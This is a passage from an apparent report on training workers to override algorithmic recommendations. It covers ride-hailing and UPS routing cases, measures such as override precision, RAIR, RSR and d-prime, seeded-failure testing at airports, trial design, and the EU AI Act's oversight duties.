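Uber and Lyft gave new drivers a short online orientation with videos. Drivers learned much of the rest from each other on Facebook and Reddit. One new driver asked for help because her rating was only 4.63 after 38 rides. Within two hours she had about 50 comments, including suggestions to put an information sheet on the back seat and to look for short trips downtown during the day. Experienced drivers also told her her rating would settle with time.

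Drivers who asked for advice on the forums often reported later that it had worked. Some would probably have improved anyway, since drivers are most likely to ask for help after an unusually bad run. But the forums gave drivers something to try, and they could partly judge from their own ratings whether it helped.

The forums were much less useful for explaining assignments and surge prices. One driver complained about getting a request from across the city when other drivers were closer to the passenger. Others sympathised, but nobody could explain it. Drivers joked about a map that showed a surge area extending into a lake. Company staff occasionally answered questions, but newer posts soon buried their replies.

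By comparing experiences, drivers could work out how to please passengers, but only the company knew how it assigned passengers to drivers. An employer can leave workers to exchange practical tips, but it needs to answer questions about the algorithm itself and keep the answers where workers can find them. Reading workers' forum posts would also show the employer which recommendations they don't understand.

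### What later research adds

Lee and colleagues' study is good evidence that these reactions occur, but not of how common they are. The drivers were volunteers who answered advertisements, and company policy prevented the researchers from interviewing Uber's and Lyft's staff. Both companies have since changed their apps, so the 2014 rules are not a guide to what drivers face now.

Kellogg and colleagues' review suggests that the methods of control are widespread. It divides them into six types, all of which the ride-hailing companies used in some form:

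| Purpose | Method | Example from Uber and Lyft |
|---|---|---|
| Directing workers | Restricting | Drivers see one request at a time and have 15 seconds to decide |
| | Recommending | A map shows where fares are higher |
| Evaluating workers | Recording | The app counts accepted and refused requests |
| | Rating | Passengers give one to five stars |
| Disciplining workers | Replacing | The company removes drivers with low scores |
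| | Rewarding | Drivers with a high acceptance rate get guaranteed hourly pay |

A course on when to override covers only the top two rows. The other four determine what happens to a worker who applies the training. Kellogg and colleagues also note that when software makes these decisions without a manager, workers have fewer chances to explain themselves and get an exception.

Lee and colleagues were surprised that most drivers didn't want more control over assignments. They thought drivers might accept having little control because they could choose their hours, or because they had never used another system. One man who also drove a taxi preferred the taxi company's system, which let him see all the requests and choose among them. Workers appear less content in later research. According to *Algorithmic Management*, a review of work published up to 2024, platform workers strongly want labour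 rights and collective representation.

That review also warns against treating ride-hailing as typical. In most workplaces, algorithms pass information or prompts to human managers, who decide what to do. Researchers have studied few workplaces other than platforms and warehouses, and have often generalized from single cases.

The effects also depend on how much power workers have. In one study the review describes, wearable devices that guide people through their tasks standardised the work in labour-intensive workplaces. Workers with little bargaining power made fewer decisions themselves, and their employers cut staff. Standardisation made the work less intense for workers who had more power.

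### Algorithmic management in ordinary workplaces

Many employees with ordinary contracts now work with software of this kind. *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises an OECD survey of more than 6,000 middle managers in six countries. The survey found that 90% of US firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan.

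These figures include any software that allocates shifts or records working time, so they don't mean that most employees are managed by an app like Uber's. Tools for punishing poor performance were much less common, at 14% across all the countries, compared with 23% for tools that reward good performance. But the reward tools can also penalize overriding, because a worker can lose a bonus over a justified override.

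Among managers whose firms used such tools, 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% said they couldn't follow the software's logic. An employee who asks one of these managers whether it is safe to override the software may not get a reliable answer.

Jarrahi, Newlands and colleagues explain in *Algorithmic management in a work context* why findings about platforms don't transfer directly to workplaces such as shops and hospitals. Uber built its workforce around its software, while a shop or hospital adds software to existing relationships between managers and staff. Employees there may be able to discuss a bad recommendation with a supervisor who knows them, but the software can also give that supervisor new ways to control them. In retail, automated scheduling lets employers change shifts at short notice to match customer demand, which can cause employees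 stress, unstable incomes and conflicts with family life.

An employer may also start using a tool to evaluate the people it was meant to help. Jarrahi and colleagues describe police officers whose department introduced data systems to monitor crime, then used them to monitor the officers. The officers saw this as a threat to their independence and the value of their experience. Before trainers tell staff that nobody will judge them on their overrides, they need to know that this will remain true if policy changes.

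Employees can negotiate such limits before their employer introduces the software. *Algorithmic Management* reports that works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees in many German firms, have significantly influenced how some employers use algorithms, but have had little effect where unions are weak. *Exploring win‑win outcomes of algorithmic management* describes a laboratory experiment in which workers, managers and works council representatives discussed the design of a new technology. It found that these discussions can produce a design that all sides expect to improve jobs without losing productivity gains. The experiment can't show whether the design would meet those expectations in practice.

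### Route planning at UPS

The delivery company UPS trained tens of thousands of employees to work with ORION, an algorithmic system that recommends the order in which each driver should make the day's 140 to 160 stops. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017), a paper by UPS staff, describes how they developed and introduced it.

The first version of the routing software found cheaper routes that drivers couldn't use, and more training would not have solved any of its problems. It changed the order of stops from day to day and ignored how staff had loaded the van, so drivers would have wasted time looking for packages. It also sent drivers late in the day to business customers who expected morning deliveries, and some of its map data was wrong.

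UPS corrected the maps and changed what the algorithm tried to minimise. In simplified form, the new version calculated

route cost = travel + waiting + penalties for lateness + penalties for an unusual order

Suppose a customer is usually somewhere between the third and tenth stop, and a new route would save $6 in travel by making that customer the fourteenth. If the algorithm adds a $2 penalty for each position outside the usual range, the four extra positions add $8. That is more than the $6 saving, so the algorithm selects a route that keeps the customer in the usual range. Drivers got a recommendation closer to what they already knew, but the trip was slightly longer.

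UPS also had to change what it taught and measured. When its head of industrial engineering saw a demonstration of ORION, he asked whether the company had been training drivers to do the wrong thing and rewarding them for it. Some of its performance measures did conflict with ORION's aims. If UPS had kept them, drivers who followed good recommendations could have scored worse.

Before drivers had to use the new routes, each driver took two simulated rides in their own van to see how the system worked. Managers played a computer game in which they tried to plan a better route than the algorithm. Staff who didn't understand a route could press a key to send the details to UPS's experts, who analysed the problem and replied. These reports also helped the experts find errors in the data. The training team had to stay at each delivery centre until the centre had met a performance target for at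 least two weeks.

UPS let drivers use their own judgement when they saw a way to improve on ORION's order of stops, according to Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs*. A driver who was ahead of schedule, for example, could make an extra stop nearby. Holland and colleagues say that ORION's changes to the usual route were better than drivers' changes on average, but that some drivers could still beat it. Sometimes the data was faulty, and sometimes the driver could judge something that the computer couldn't.

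UPS spent about $295 million developing and introducing ORION, which had saved $320 million by the end of 2015. UPS expected it to save 100 million miles a year once all 55,000 US drivers were using it, or about seven miles per driver per working day. A UPS finance team with no stake in the project verified the savings.

The results don't show how much the training contributed, because UPS improved its maps, routes and planning at the same time, and Holland and colleagues don't compare trained drivers with untrained ones. They also don't report how often drivers departed from the route or whether those departures saved money. Their account is strong evidence that the whole programme paid off, but it can't show that UPS chose the right balance between following the recommended route and overriding it.

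The savings from ORION also don't show that drivers were better off. INFORMS (2016), a professional society that gave ORION an award, quotes a UPS video in which a driver reports going from 110 stops a day to between 115 and 118 in the same time. The driver welcomed the system because it left more attention for safety and customers, but another driver might see the extra stops as more work.

UPS drivers had a protection that the Uber and Lyft drivers lacked. Kellogg and colleagues report that the UPS drivers' union reached an agreement under which the company had to tell drivers about tracking and could not discipline them using tracking data alone. A driver who left the recommended route to avoid a blocked road would therefore have some protection if the data made the detour look like wasted time. A supervisor could still discipline the driver by combining the data with other evidence.

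### Checking whether workers can afford to override

An employer, union or outside reviewer could take the following steps to find out whether overriding costs workers money or status. The steps draw on the problems in these cases, and are not an established test. (EU law protects the staff who oversee a platform's automated decisions from punishment for overriding them, but a driver who declines a passenger isn't in that role.)

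1. List every score, bonus, ranking and rule for allocating work that an override could affect. Include indirect effects, such as a lower speed score because the worker stopped to check something. Ask the software's supplier as well as local managers, who may not know how it calculates the scores.

2. Collect cases in which the recommendation was clearly wrong and the worker overrode it. Follow each one through the records to see whether it changed a score, and whether that score later changed the worker's pay, shifts or assignments. If there are too few cases, ask volunteers to make some justified overrides, and guarantee their pay while the test lasts.

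3. Compare these workers with similar colleagues who followed wrong recommendations. Suppose average weekly pay falls from $800 to $770 among those who overrode, and from $800 to $795 among those who followed. The gap of $25 is a rough estimate of what overriding cost. It could also reflect other differences between the groups, so the reviewer should look for the rule that caused it.

4. Ask workers in confidence what they think would happen if they overrode a bad recommendation. Someone other than their manager should ask. If workers expect a penalty that doesn't exist, the employer has to convince them of that, perhaps by publishing examples of colleagues who overrode and kept their bonus.

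5. Test the appeal process. Take a sample of complaints about unfair scores and count how many got an answer, how long it took, and how often someone corrected the score and repaid lost earnings. An appeal that succeeds after two months may be too late for a worker who has already lost shifts.

6. Look for workarounds, such as workers logging off in particular places or changing an entry several times before accepting the result. Ask what they were trying to avoid. If workarounds are common, a low override rate is poor evidence that workers agree with the recommendations.

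7. For a trial period, stop counting justified overrides against a randomly chosen half of the workers, and tell them so. If they reject more wrong recommendations than the other half, the penalty was probably deterring them. If they also reject many more correct ones, the employer needs a better way to tell justified overrides from the rest before extending the change to everyone.

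## Measuring whether the training worked

After a course, an employer can easily count how often operators override recommendations, because most software already logs overrides. It is harder to find out whether they override the right ones. An employer can't assume that a course helped, since *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes that the benefits of training people to oversee AI seem inconsistent.

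### What an override rate leaves out

*Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), a review of earlier research, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of warnings about medicines. Some of these overrides are sound, so a high rate doesn't necessarily mean doctors are careless.

Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, studied 157,483 alerts at US outpatient practices. Doctors overrode about half of them, and reviewers who checked a sample of the overrides judged about half appropriate. Two types of alert had almost the same override rate but very different results:

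| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's allergies | 77.4% | 92% |
| Patient's kidney function | 78.0% | 12% |

A patient's record may list an allergy to a medicine that the patient has since taken safely, in which case the doctor is right to override the alert. A course that persuaded doctors to obey more allergy alerts would therefore mostly deprive patients of medicines they could take, whereas persuading doctors to obey more kidney alerts would mostly prevent mistakes. The reviewers relied on patients' records, so their judgements could be wrong, but such errors can't easily explain a gap of 80 percentage points.

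A low override rate is just as ambiguous, because operators may be following a tool that is nearly always right or may have stopped reading its recommendations.

### What to log

An employer needs five pieces of information about each case:

| Record | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's first judgement | "Order 140 loaves" | Shows whether the recommendation changed anything |
| Recommendation, with the software version | "Order 100", version 3.2 | Shows what the operator saw |
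| Final decision | 140 loaves | Shows whether the operator followed it |
| Reason | "Street festival on Saturday" | Helps to tell an override from a recommendation nobody read |
| Outcome | Sold 138 | Shows who was right |

Employers most often leave out the operator's first judgement, made before seeing the recommendation. Suppose two operators both end up agreeing with the tool in 92 of 100 cases. The first initially agreed with it in 85 cases and switched in 7 of the other 15 (47%). The second initially agreed in 60 cases and switched in 32 of the other 40 (80%). Their final agreement rates are the same, but the second operator gave way much more often after disagreeing with the tool.

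Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore define reliance only for cases where the person and the AI disagree:

reliance = P(final decision matches the AI | first judgement differs from the AI)

When a person and the AI agree from the start, researchers can't tell whether the person relied on the AI or would have made the same decision without it. Researchers still often report measures that don't show whether people could tell good advice from bad. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions and eight reported how often people agreed with the AI.

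Recording a first judgement takes time, and making one can change how people respond to the recommendation. An employer can limit both problems by asking for first judgements in only a small random sample of cases. It can also estimate reliance without them by having one group judge cases without the tool and another group judge the same cases with it, a method Berger and colleagues applied to some of their datasets. If 40% of the unaided group disagree with a recommendation but only 25% of those who see it do, about 15 in every 40 people who would have disagreed followed it instead. This method gives an average for the group but can't score individual operators.

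### Precision, recall and relative reliance

An employer can calculate override precision (the share of overridden recommendations that were wrong) and override recall (the share of wrong recommendations that operators overrode) without a first judgement. With one, it can also measure how well operators settle disagreements. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two measures for this. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is how often people who start out wrong accept advice that is right. *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is how often people who start out right reject advice that is wrong:

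RAIR = switches from a wrong judgement to right advice / cases with a wrong first judgement and right advice

RSR = right judgements kept against wrong advice / cases with a right first judgement and wrong advice

RAIR and RSR both range from 0 to 1, and a perfect operator would score 1 on each. Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's verdict. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. People who saw only the verdict had an RAIR of 0.30 and an RSR of 0.72.

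An RSR of 72% means that people gave up a right answer 28% of the time, almost as often as they gave up a wrong one (30%). Schemmer and colleagues take the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but people seem to have been reluctant to change their minds whatever the advice. An employer who looked only at RSR would mistake that reluctance for good judgement.

For people who also saw which words had influenced the AI, RAIR rose to 39%. RSR fell to 69%, though that fall could easily be due to chance. Their final answers were right 56% of the time, compared with 54% for the others, a difference that could also be due to chance.

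RAIR and RSR leave out cases where the operator and the tool make the same mistake. Schemmer and colleagues exclude them because the operator has no disagreement to settle. These shared mistakes can do the most damage because nobody questions them, so an employer has to look for them in the outcomes.

### Separating judgement from suspicion

A course can raise override recall just by making operators suspicious of every recommendation. *Signal detection theory*, developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, can separate this suspicion from better judgement. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

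Imagine that each recommendation causes the operator some amount of doubt, and that the operator overrides it when the doubt passes a certain threshold. Wrong recommendations cause more doubt on average, but some right ones look suspicious and some wrong ones look fine. *Discrimination*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how far apart the two averages are. The *threshold*, c, measures how much doubt it takes to make the operator override:

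d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the override recall, and F is the share of right recommendations that the operator overrides. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.16) is about −1. An operator who overrides right and wrong recommendations equally often has a d′ of zero. The formulas assume that the operator's doubt follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong recommendations, which is only roughly true.

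In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, H is 30/100, or 0.30, and F is 50/900, or 0.056, so d′ is −0.52 − (−1.59), or 1.07. Suppose an employer tries two courses and gets these results:

| | Before | After training A | After training B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden (of 100) | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Right recommendations overridden (of 900) | 50 | 40 | 128 |
| Override rate | 8.0% | 9.0% | 17.8% |
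| Override precision | 37.5% | 55.6% | 28.1% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.07 | 1.70 | 1.07 |
| Threshold (c) | 1.06 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 91% | 82.2% |

Training A improved the operators' judgement. They caught 20 more errors and overrode 10 fewer correct recommendations, although their override rate hardly changed. Training B more than doubled the override rate. Its operators also caught 20 more errors, but they overrode 78 more correct recommendations. Their d′ stayed the same because the training made them more suspicious without improving their judgement.

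Suspicion can still be worth teaching if missed errors do enough harm. Training B would reduce total harm if following a wrong recommendation did more than 3.9 times as much harm as overriding a right one. Training A would be better than B at any ratio, since its trainees catch as many errors and override fewer right recommendations.

Before choosing a course, an employer can use the two measures to find out what its operators need. Berger and colleagues calculated them for ten datasets, counting only cases where the person and the AI disagreed. (Their paper scores how people accept advice, so a high c there means reluctance to take advice, but here it means reluctance to override it.) In a dataset on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, and people would have done much better by taking more of its advice. In another on book reviews, people were right 88% of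 the time and the AI 84%. Taking more or less advice would have helped little there, and people needed to get better at telling which advice was right.

If the threshold is wrong, showing operators how their own accuracy compares with the tool's may be enough. If d′ is low, they need to learn where the tool fails, but training may not be the only problem. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists badly designed screens and too little time among the things that stop people noticing a fault.

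Guo and colleagues make a similar distinction but measure it by how much performance is lost, which can account for how serious each kind of mistake is. Suppose the tool alone gets 80% of cases right and people alone get fewer. An ideal chooser, who sees only what operators can see and makes the best possible choice between the tool's answer and the person's, would get 90%, so collaboration could add 10 points. If the ideal chooser had to follow the tool exactly as often as the real operators do, the score would be 87%. The real operators get 79%.

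reliance loss = (90 − 87) / 10 = 30%

discrimination loss = (87 − 79) / 10 = 80%

These operators lose some accuracy by following the tool too often or too rarely overall, but they lose far more by choosing the wrong cases in which to follow it. The losses add up to more than 100% because the operators do worse than the tool alone. The method requires enough data to estimate what an ideal chooser could achieve, and a small employer may not have that much.

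### Testing with seeded failures

A good tool makes few mistakes, and often nobody finds out about them. An employer can get more data by seeding failures, but a handful of tests says little about any one operator. If an operator catches the same share of failures each time, the uncertainty shrinks as follows:

| Seeded failures caught | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58–92% |
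| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71–87% |
| 320 of 400 | 80% | 76–84% |

Someone who catches only 65% of failures in the long run has about a one in eight chance of catching at least 16 out of 20. An employer that judged each operator on 20 tests would therefore pass some weak operators and fail some strong ones. Pooling the results of 20 operators with 20 tests each gives a much better estimate of the group's performance.

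The test also has to include correct recommendations. Operators from training A and training B would both catch half of the wrong recommendations, so a test of only wrong recommendations would give the two courses the same score. It would not detect that training B had made operators reject good advice.

Each kind of failure needs its own score, since the students in the Berlin experiments who had practised on missed alarms were no better at spotting a wrong diagnosis. The failures in the test should also resemble the tool's real ones, and the easiest way to ensure this is to reuse recommendations the tool got wrong. Invented errors may be too obvious, which would inflate the operators' scores.

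### Threat image projection

Airports have seeded failures in live work for decades. Security screeners look at X-ray images of bags, and a system called *threat image projection* adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to some of them, typically 1–4%. When a screener sees something suspicious and presses a button, the system immediately shows whether it had added a picture. If it had, the screener examines the image again without the added picture. If it hadn't, staff search the bag.

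In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to find out how many images it takes to measure one screener's performance with adequate *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than luck. About 100 images gave a reliability of 0.7, provided screeners missed more than 10% of the images on average. If everyone scores close to 100%, the scores can't be used to tell good screeners from weaker ones.

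Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 good enough for a first impression or for comparing groups. If a score has consequences for someone, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Reliability in their data grew with the number of images as a standard formula predicts:

new reliability = k × old reliability / [1 + (k − 1) × old reliability]

Here k is how many times longer the new test is. At this airport, where the system added a picture to about 2.9% of bags, the formula implies:

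| Reliability | Images needed | Bags the screener has to examine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100 | 3,400 |
| 0.8 | 170 | 5,900 |
| 0.9 | 390 | 13,300 |

A busy screener can get through 13,300 bags, but a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would need more than two years to see that many patients.

A reliable score could still measure the wrong thing, such as skill at recognising fake pictures. Buser and colleagues cite research in which screeners judged about a third of the images unrealistic, so they compared the scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners with better scores also did better in these tests. Earlier research had found a modest correlation in one set of data and none in another.

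The quality of the images matters a lot. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends using a large library of representative items and allowing for each image's difficulty, which depends partly on the angle of the item and how cluttered the bag is. In the UK, the defence company QinetiQ reviews new images for quality on behalf of the authorities, according to its *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*.

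Threat image projection is an imperfect model for testing overrides. The scanners in Buser and colleagues' study had no automatic explosive detection, so screeners looked for threats without a recommendation. Maguire and Dunn evaluated the method for the FAA on a scanner that does detect explosives automatically. The usual version also records only how many added threats a screener finds. Someone who stopped every bag would get a perfect score, and training B would benefit from this weakness. A different version shows pictures of whole bags, including some without threats, so it can also count false alarms.

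### Seeding live work safely

A seeded threat at an airport can't hurt anyone because the gun doesn't exist, but a seeded wrong dose could kill a patient if a doctor accepted it and the pharmacy sent it out. An employer should therefore seed errors into live work only after testing a safeguard that automatically stops any accepted error before it takes effect. Without one, it can use simulated cases or replay old ones.

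Even a safe test takes up an operator's time and may make a patient wait longer, which the patient hasn't agreed to. Seeding tests is easier to justify if each one takes a few seconds and the system suspends them during emergencies.

Operators should know that the employer seeds failures, but not when. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew that failures were seeded. Secret tests could make staff feel that the employer is trying to trap them. Operators also need to know what the scores are for. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores, which gives screeners a reason to try hard but also to learn what the fake images look like.

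An operator may dismiss a real failure as another test. The airport system therefore requires the same response to both and reveals a test only after the screener has acted. A hospital could do the same by having doctors report any suspect advice before they learn whether someone planted it. The hospital would also have to remove planted errors from patients' records and from any data it uses to retrain the tool.

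Seeding failures can also change the performance it is meant to measure. If a tool is wrong in 1% of cases and the employer seeds failures in another 3%, operators see about four times as many errors. People find rare targets more easily when the targets are less rare, so airports count this as a benefit. But the scores show how well operators perform while the tests continue, and operators may do worse if the tests stop. As with training drills, the employer should tell operators the tool's true error rate.

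### A randomised trial of the training

Operators who take a course may improve because of the course, or because they gain experience, the tool gets better or managers start paying attention. A randomised trial can separate the effect of the course from the other causes. Suppose a group of hospitals wants to test a half-day course that drills doctors on failures of its prescribing software. It could randomly assign half of its wards to the course and the other half to an ordinary briefing of the same length, then give those wards the course when the trial ends. Assigning whole wards makes trained doctors less likely to pass on what they have learned to the comparison group.

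Both groups would then go through the same measurements:

| When | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Before the training | Simulated cases with right and wrong recommendations |
| The following week | New cases of the same kind |
| Six months later | New cases again, without warning or revision |
| Throughout | Log of live decisions, and harm to patients from medication errors |

The delayed test matters because people may forget what they learned or stop making the effort. The hospitals should choose harm to patients as the main outcome in advance, and have it assessed by reviewers who don't know which wards had the course. They should also analyze doctors who missed the course as part of the group they were assigned to. If the trial dropped them, the trained group might look better just because its busiest or least motivated doctors were left out.

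Harm is the outcome that counts, but it's rare, so a trial needs many patients to detect a change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, the hospitals would need about 10,800 patients in each group, and more if patients on the same ward tend to have similar results. The simulated cases need far fewer. About 93 independent tests per group would be enough to detect a rise in override recall from 30% to 50%. (Ten tests of the same doctor give less information than one test each of ten doctors, so the actual number would be higher.)

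If doctors catch more errors in simulations but patients come to as much harm as before, the tool's real errors may differ from the simulated ones, or too few of them may be dangerous. The doctors may also be rejecting more good advice. The log of live decisions can help show which explanation is right.

Many employers can't afford a trial of this size. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking human oversight. An auditor can use a checklist, which might include whether staff have had adequate training, or can test whether staff catch the system's errors. Checklists are easier to carry out, but an employer may pass one even if its staff catch nothing. Tests give better evidence but take more time and expertise. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by testing when a checklist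 leaves doubts. A small employer could skip measuring harm and randomise only the simulated tests, which would show whether the course changed decisions but not whether it helped patients.

Borrowing results from published experiments is risky. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, mostly people recruited online, and few examined how reliance changes over time.

### When some outcomes are missing

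An employer often learns the outcome of only some decisions. In the earlier biopsy example, the hospital gets results only for the 100 biopsies that the doctor ordered against the algorithm's advice. Five of them found cancer, so the hospital would calculate a precision of 5%. But the doctor also skipped 100 biopsies that the algorithm recommended and was right about 85 of them, so the true precision was 45% (90 of 200).

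The hospital could follow up a random sample of the patients who had no biopsy. If it scanned 20 of the 100 and found 3 cancers, it would estimate that 15 of the 100 had cancer, although the true number could plausibly be between 5 and 36. Seeded failures avoid the problem because the tester knows the right answer.

Even a complete set of outcomes can mislead an employer that counts the wrong ones. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, point out that some thyroid cancers would never have caused trouble. A course that taught doctors to find more of these cancers would raise their recall, but could also lead to unnecessary operations. Li and Wang argue that hospitals should judge AI by the decisions it changes and whether patients benefit.

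### When an update makes old scores stale

Operators' scores depend partly on the tool. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to decide whether invented patients had a cold, flu or dengue fever. Each person used two versions of an AI, one of them trained on data with too many dengue cases. People were worse at judging when to rely on that version.

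An update that improves the tool can also make operators look worse. Suppose a tool makes 100 errors, of which 60 are obvious and 40 are subtle. Operators catch 45 of the obvious ones and 5 of the subtle ones, so their recall is 50%. An update then removes 50 of the obvious errors. With the same skill as before, operators now catch about 7 or 8 of the 10 remaining obvious errors and 5 of the 40 subtle ones, so their recall falls to about 25%. A manager who compared the two figures might order unnecessary retraining.

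An employer can keep a fixed set of old test cases to check whether the operators have changed, and add new cases based on the errors the tool makes after an update. During a trial, it should postpone updates or install them for both groups on the same day.

In their paper on compliance, Langer and colleagues leave open how often to repeat tests after updates or changes of staff. Before installing an update, an employer could run 1,000 past cases through the new version. If only three recommendations change, and none of them is dangerous, the operators' old scores are probably still a fair guide. If 150 change, the employer should test its operators again on the kinds of case where the recommendations differ.

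## What the law requires of training and override powers

The main EU and US federal rules on human oversight require organisations to train the people who oversee AI and, for its more serious uses, to let them override it. None of the rules specifies what share of wrong recommendations operators must catch. Some of the training and override duties don't apply yet, and the EU changed several of the dates in 2026.

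### The AI Act's new dates

The EU's AI Act binds organisations without the need for national laws to implement it. It distinguishes *providers*, which develop AI systems, from *deployers*, which use them in their work. Its strictest rules cover *high-risk* systems. These include AI for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring and managing workers, and AI in certain products that already need safety approval under the laws listed in Annex I, such as many medical devices.

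*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026. It weakened the duty to teach staff about AI. It also postponed the duties on human oversight, partly because technical standards were late, but did not change the wording of those duties.

| Duty | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025 | Already applies, in a weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
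| Oversight of Annex III uses, such as hiring (Articles 14 and 26) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Oversight of AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices (Articles 14 and 26) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The oversight duties don't apply to a high-risk system that is on the market before its start date unless its design later changes significantly. A private employer that keeps using a hiring tool from 2026 might therefore never have to meet those duties for that tool. Public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their systems haven't changed.

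Guides published before July may give the old dates. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, told hospitals to prepare for August 2026 and cited a study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready. Their main practical advice, that hospitals should start training clinicians before the law requires it, still holds because clinicians can't oversee or override a system they don't understand.

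### Article 4: teaching staff about AI

Article 4 applies to all AI systems, including low-risk ones such as software that recommends how much bread a shop should order. It used to require organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Organisations now have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. According to the Omnibus, the old duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular.

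The measures must take account of what staff already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect. The bread shop could probably comply with a short briefing on what its software does and where it goes wrong. A hospital would find it harder to defend showing every employee the same general video. But Article 4 doesn't specify any content, number of hours or exam, so an organisation can comply with a course that leaves staff no better at spotting errors. General AI courses may well have that result. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

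### Article 14: designing systems that people can override

Article 14 binds providers. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires them to supply high-risk systems in a form that enables overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. For a tool that scores job applicants, compliance might look like this:

| Overseers must be able to | Possible compliance | What Article 14 leaves undefined |
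|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice faults | Error rates for different kinds of applicant | How many faults they must notice |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A lesson and reminders on screen | Whether the awareness must change their decisions |
| Interpret the output correctly | An explanation of what a score of 7 means | How often they may misread it |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A button to invite an applicant the tool rejected | How much effort an override may take |
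| Stop the system safely | A way to pause automatic rejections | How quickly it must stop |

When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, the Act requires at least two competent, trained people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work. Article 14 doesn't specify whether the second person may know the first person's answer. Berger and colleagues' tiebreakers judged each case without knowing the first person's answer, which kept their judgements independent.

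The duty on automation bias is the hardest to interpret. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that providers may treat it as a duty to print a notice. A notice might achieve little, since Lyell and colleagues' students followed most false alerts despite a warning. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, so providers should have to take measures that make the bias less likely. However, the deployer controls some causes of the bias, such as tiredness and a heavy workload.

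A regulator would also struggle to prove a breach. One bad decision can't show that automation bias was at work, and re-enacting the process as an experiment would be slow and expensive. No standard test exists. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could look at what overseers learned about the bias or use time stamps to check whether the overseers had paid enough attention.

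Sometimes people also disagree about which decision was right. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a hiring tool's provider considers the results fair if women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's. The tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. An overseer might still accept the result, because selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. The provider's threshold doesn't determine whether accepting it was automation bias or good judgement, and EU discrimination law doesn't depend on that threshold.

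Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions automation bias but not the opposite error of rejecting good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that providers may therefore design systems that encourage too much doubt. The extra mistakes would harm deployers and the people whose cases they decide.

### Article 26: choosing and supporting overseers

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A hospital could show compliance by naming its overseers, recording their training on the particular system, and giving them written permission to override it and enough time to check its recommendations. A nurse who needs a manager's approval for every override lacks authority if no manager is on duty.

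The Act doesn't define how much competence or training is "necessary", and deployers can organise oversight in their own way. Laux and Ruschemeier think the two articles should be read together, so that deployers also have to address any causes of automation bias that are within their control. This reading is plausible, but Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias. The Commission has to issue guidelines on both articles, which may settle some of these questions.

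Deployers must also:

- follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works
- suspend the system and alert the provider or distributor and the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk
- keep the logs it generates for at least six months, where they control them
- tell affected workers and their representatives before using it in a workplace

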